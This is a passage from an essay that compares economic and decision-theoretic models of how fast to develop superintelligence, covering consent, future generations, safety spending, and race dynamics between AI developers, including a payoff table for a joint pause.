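In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that few people have the preferences Bostrom's calculation assumes. Most people would probably find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

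A defender of speed could answer that people dying of cancer never consented to a delay either. But failing to rescue someone is usually a lesser wrong than exposing them to a new danger. The objection about consent doesn't depend on the death rate or how quickly safety improves, so a better model wouldn't remove it.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they accept. In Bostrom's simplest model, the same reasoning would justify a treatment certain to kill 96% of people if the rest lived for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept as public policy.

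Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. One critic in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy", but expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison and slogan as arguments for speed anyway.

### Once future people count

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in 2003. *Astronomical Waste* favours safety over speed, even though it argues that every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives, because a civilisation spread across the stars could support vast numbers of people for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about 10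 million years.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people. In 2026, Bostrom cites the earlier article as showing that very long delays can be best when future generations count, and he leaves that side of the question for later work. He had already recognised the difference in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 27*, the book says that concern for existing people favours speed, since advanced technology might save them.

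Jones's second model seems to justify accepting a high risk from AI, but it again assumes that the alternative is never having AI. In the model, a planner who cared equally about all generations might accept up to a 50% risk of extinction if AI would permanently double everyone's lifespan. If people can have the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, nearly all future generations still get the longer lives, and the argument for accepting the higher risk disappears.

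Concern for future people doesn't justify delaying AI forever, because humanity could go extinct from other causes in the meantime. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when another year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk of extinction from other causes during that year. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI is down to about 1%, which takes around 22 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity as a whole. He also found that developers who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should.

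### Buying safety with money

Spending can also reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

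How much society should spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people now alive. If future people count as much as one more generation of today's size, the best share rises to 29.5%.

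Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In about two-thirds of the runs, the best amount was at least 1% of output, or roughly $290 billion a year for the United States. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's publication, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

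His main case also shows when spending money is a better remedy than delay. If the risk is 1% and only half of it can be removed, a year's delay can cut the risk by at most 0.5 percentage points, less than the 0.75 needed to justify the delay if AI would prevent all deaths. Research done alongside development avoids the harm of delay. If the risk is 20% and half of it can be removed, a delay of several years could easily be justified, provided that researchers use the time well.

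AI companies have less reason to pay for safety than society does, because a company that waits bears most of the commercial cost while everyone shares the protection. Jones notes that the companies' actions have huge effects on other people, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

### What if a rival carries on?

Many developers say that a careful company which stops will hand its lead to a careless one. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival. Its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if launched today, and each month of further work lowers that risk by half a percentage point. The rival's system would carry a 20% risk, and whichever company launches first can prevent the other from launching. Waiting six months lowers the risk to 7%. If the company waits a month longer, the rival launches first and the risk rises to 20%.

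In this case, the leading company should use its lead to work on safety but not delay further once the lead is gone. Bostrom considers such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But it can't last long, because he estimates the leader's advantage at a few months. He also thinks it unclear which company is ahead.

The argument against waiting longer assumes that the first launch stops the second. Suppose instead that both companies will launch regardless, and that their risks are independent. The total risk is then 28% if the careful company launches today and 24% if it waits until its own risk is 5%. The rival may also slow down if it has less to copy, as ChinaTalk expects of Chinese companies. If Anthropic's six-week delay held back all the benefits of AI, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile.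 The required cut is smaller if other companies keep working, because most of the benefits still arrive on time, though most of the danger does too.

Even when the argument against waiting alone succeeds, it can support waiting together. Suppose a catastrophe costs each of two developers 100, and getting ahead of the other is worth 6 to the winner and costs the loser 6. The risk is 5% if both pause, 15% if only one does and 20% if neither does. The first developer's expected results are:

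| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −21 |
| Race | −9 | −20 |

Pausing is slightly worse for a developer than racing if its rival races, but clearly better if its rival pauses. Each developer would therefore keep to a joint pause if it could check that the other was doing the same. If getting ahead is worth 12 instead of 6, racing against a rival that pauses brings −3, which is better than the −5 from a joint pause. An agreement would then need a penalty greater than 2 for racing, as well as checks. In both cases, the developers do much better if they both pause than if they both race.

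Bostrom sees room for an agreement of this kind if American and Chinese projects are closely matched. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. He is warier of a broad ban, because countries that refuse to join could carry on and members could cheat in secret. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Strict worldwide enforcement would reduce these problems, but it might make a temporary pause permanent or give governments dangerous powers. A pause could also create a compute overhang. These are reasons to agree, before a joint pause begins, on how it will end, but they don't show that racing is safer.

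The companies' stated positions moved towards joint limits during 2026. According to Haggstrom, Amodei insisted early in the year, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that pushing ahead was the only option. By September Amodei and Altman both favoured slowing down, though President Trump was sceptical. The EU had already made its AI Act binding on every company that offers powerful models in Europe, so a developer that does so can't escape the safety rules by moving its headquarters.
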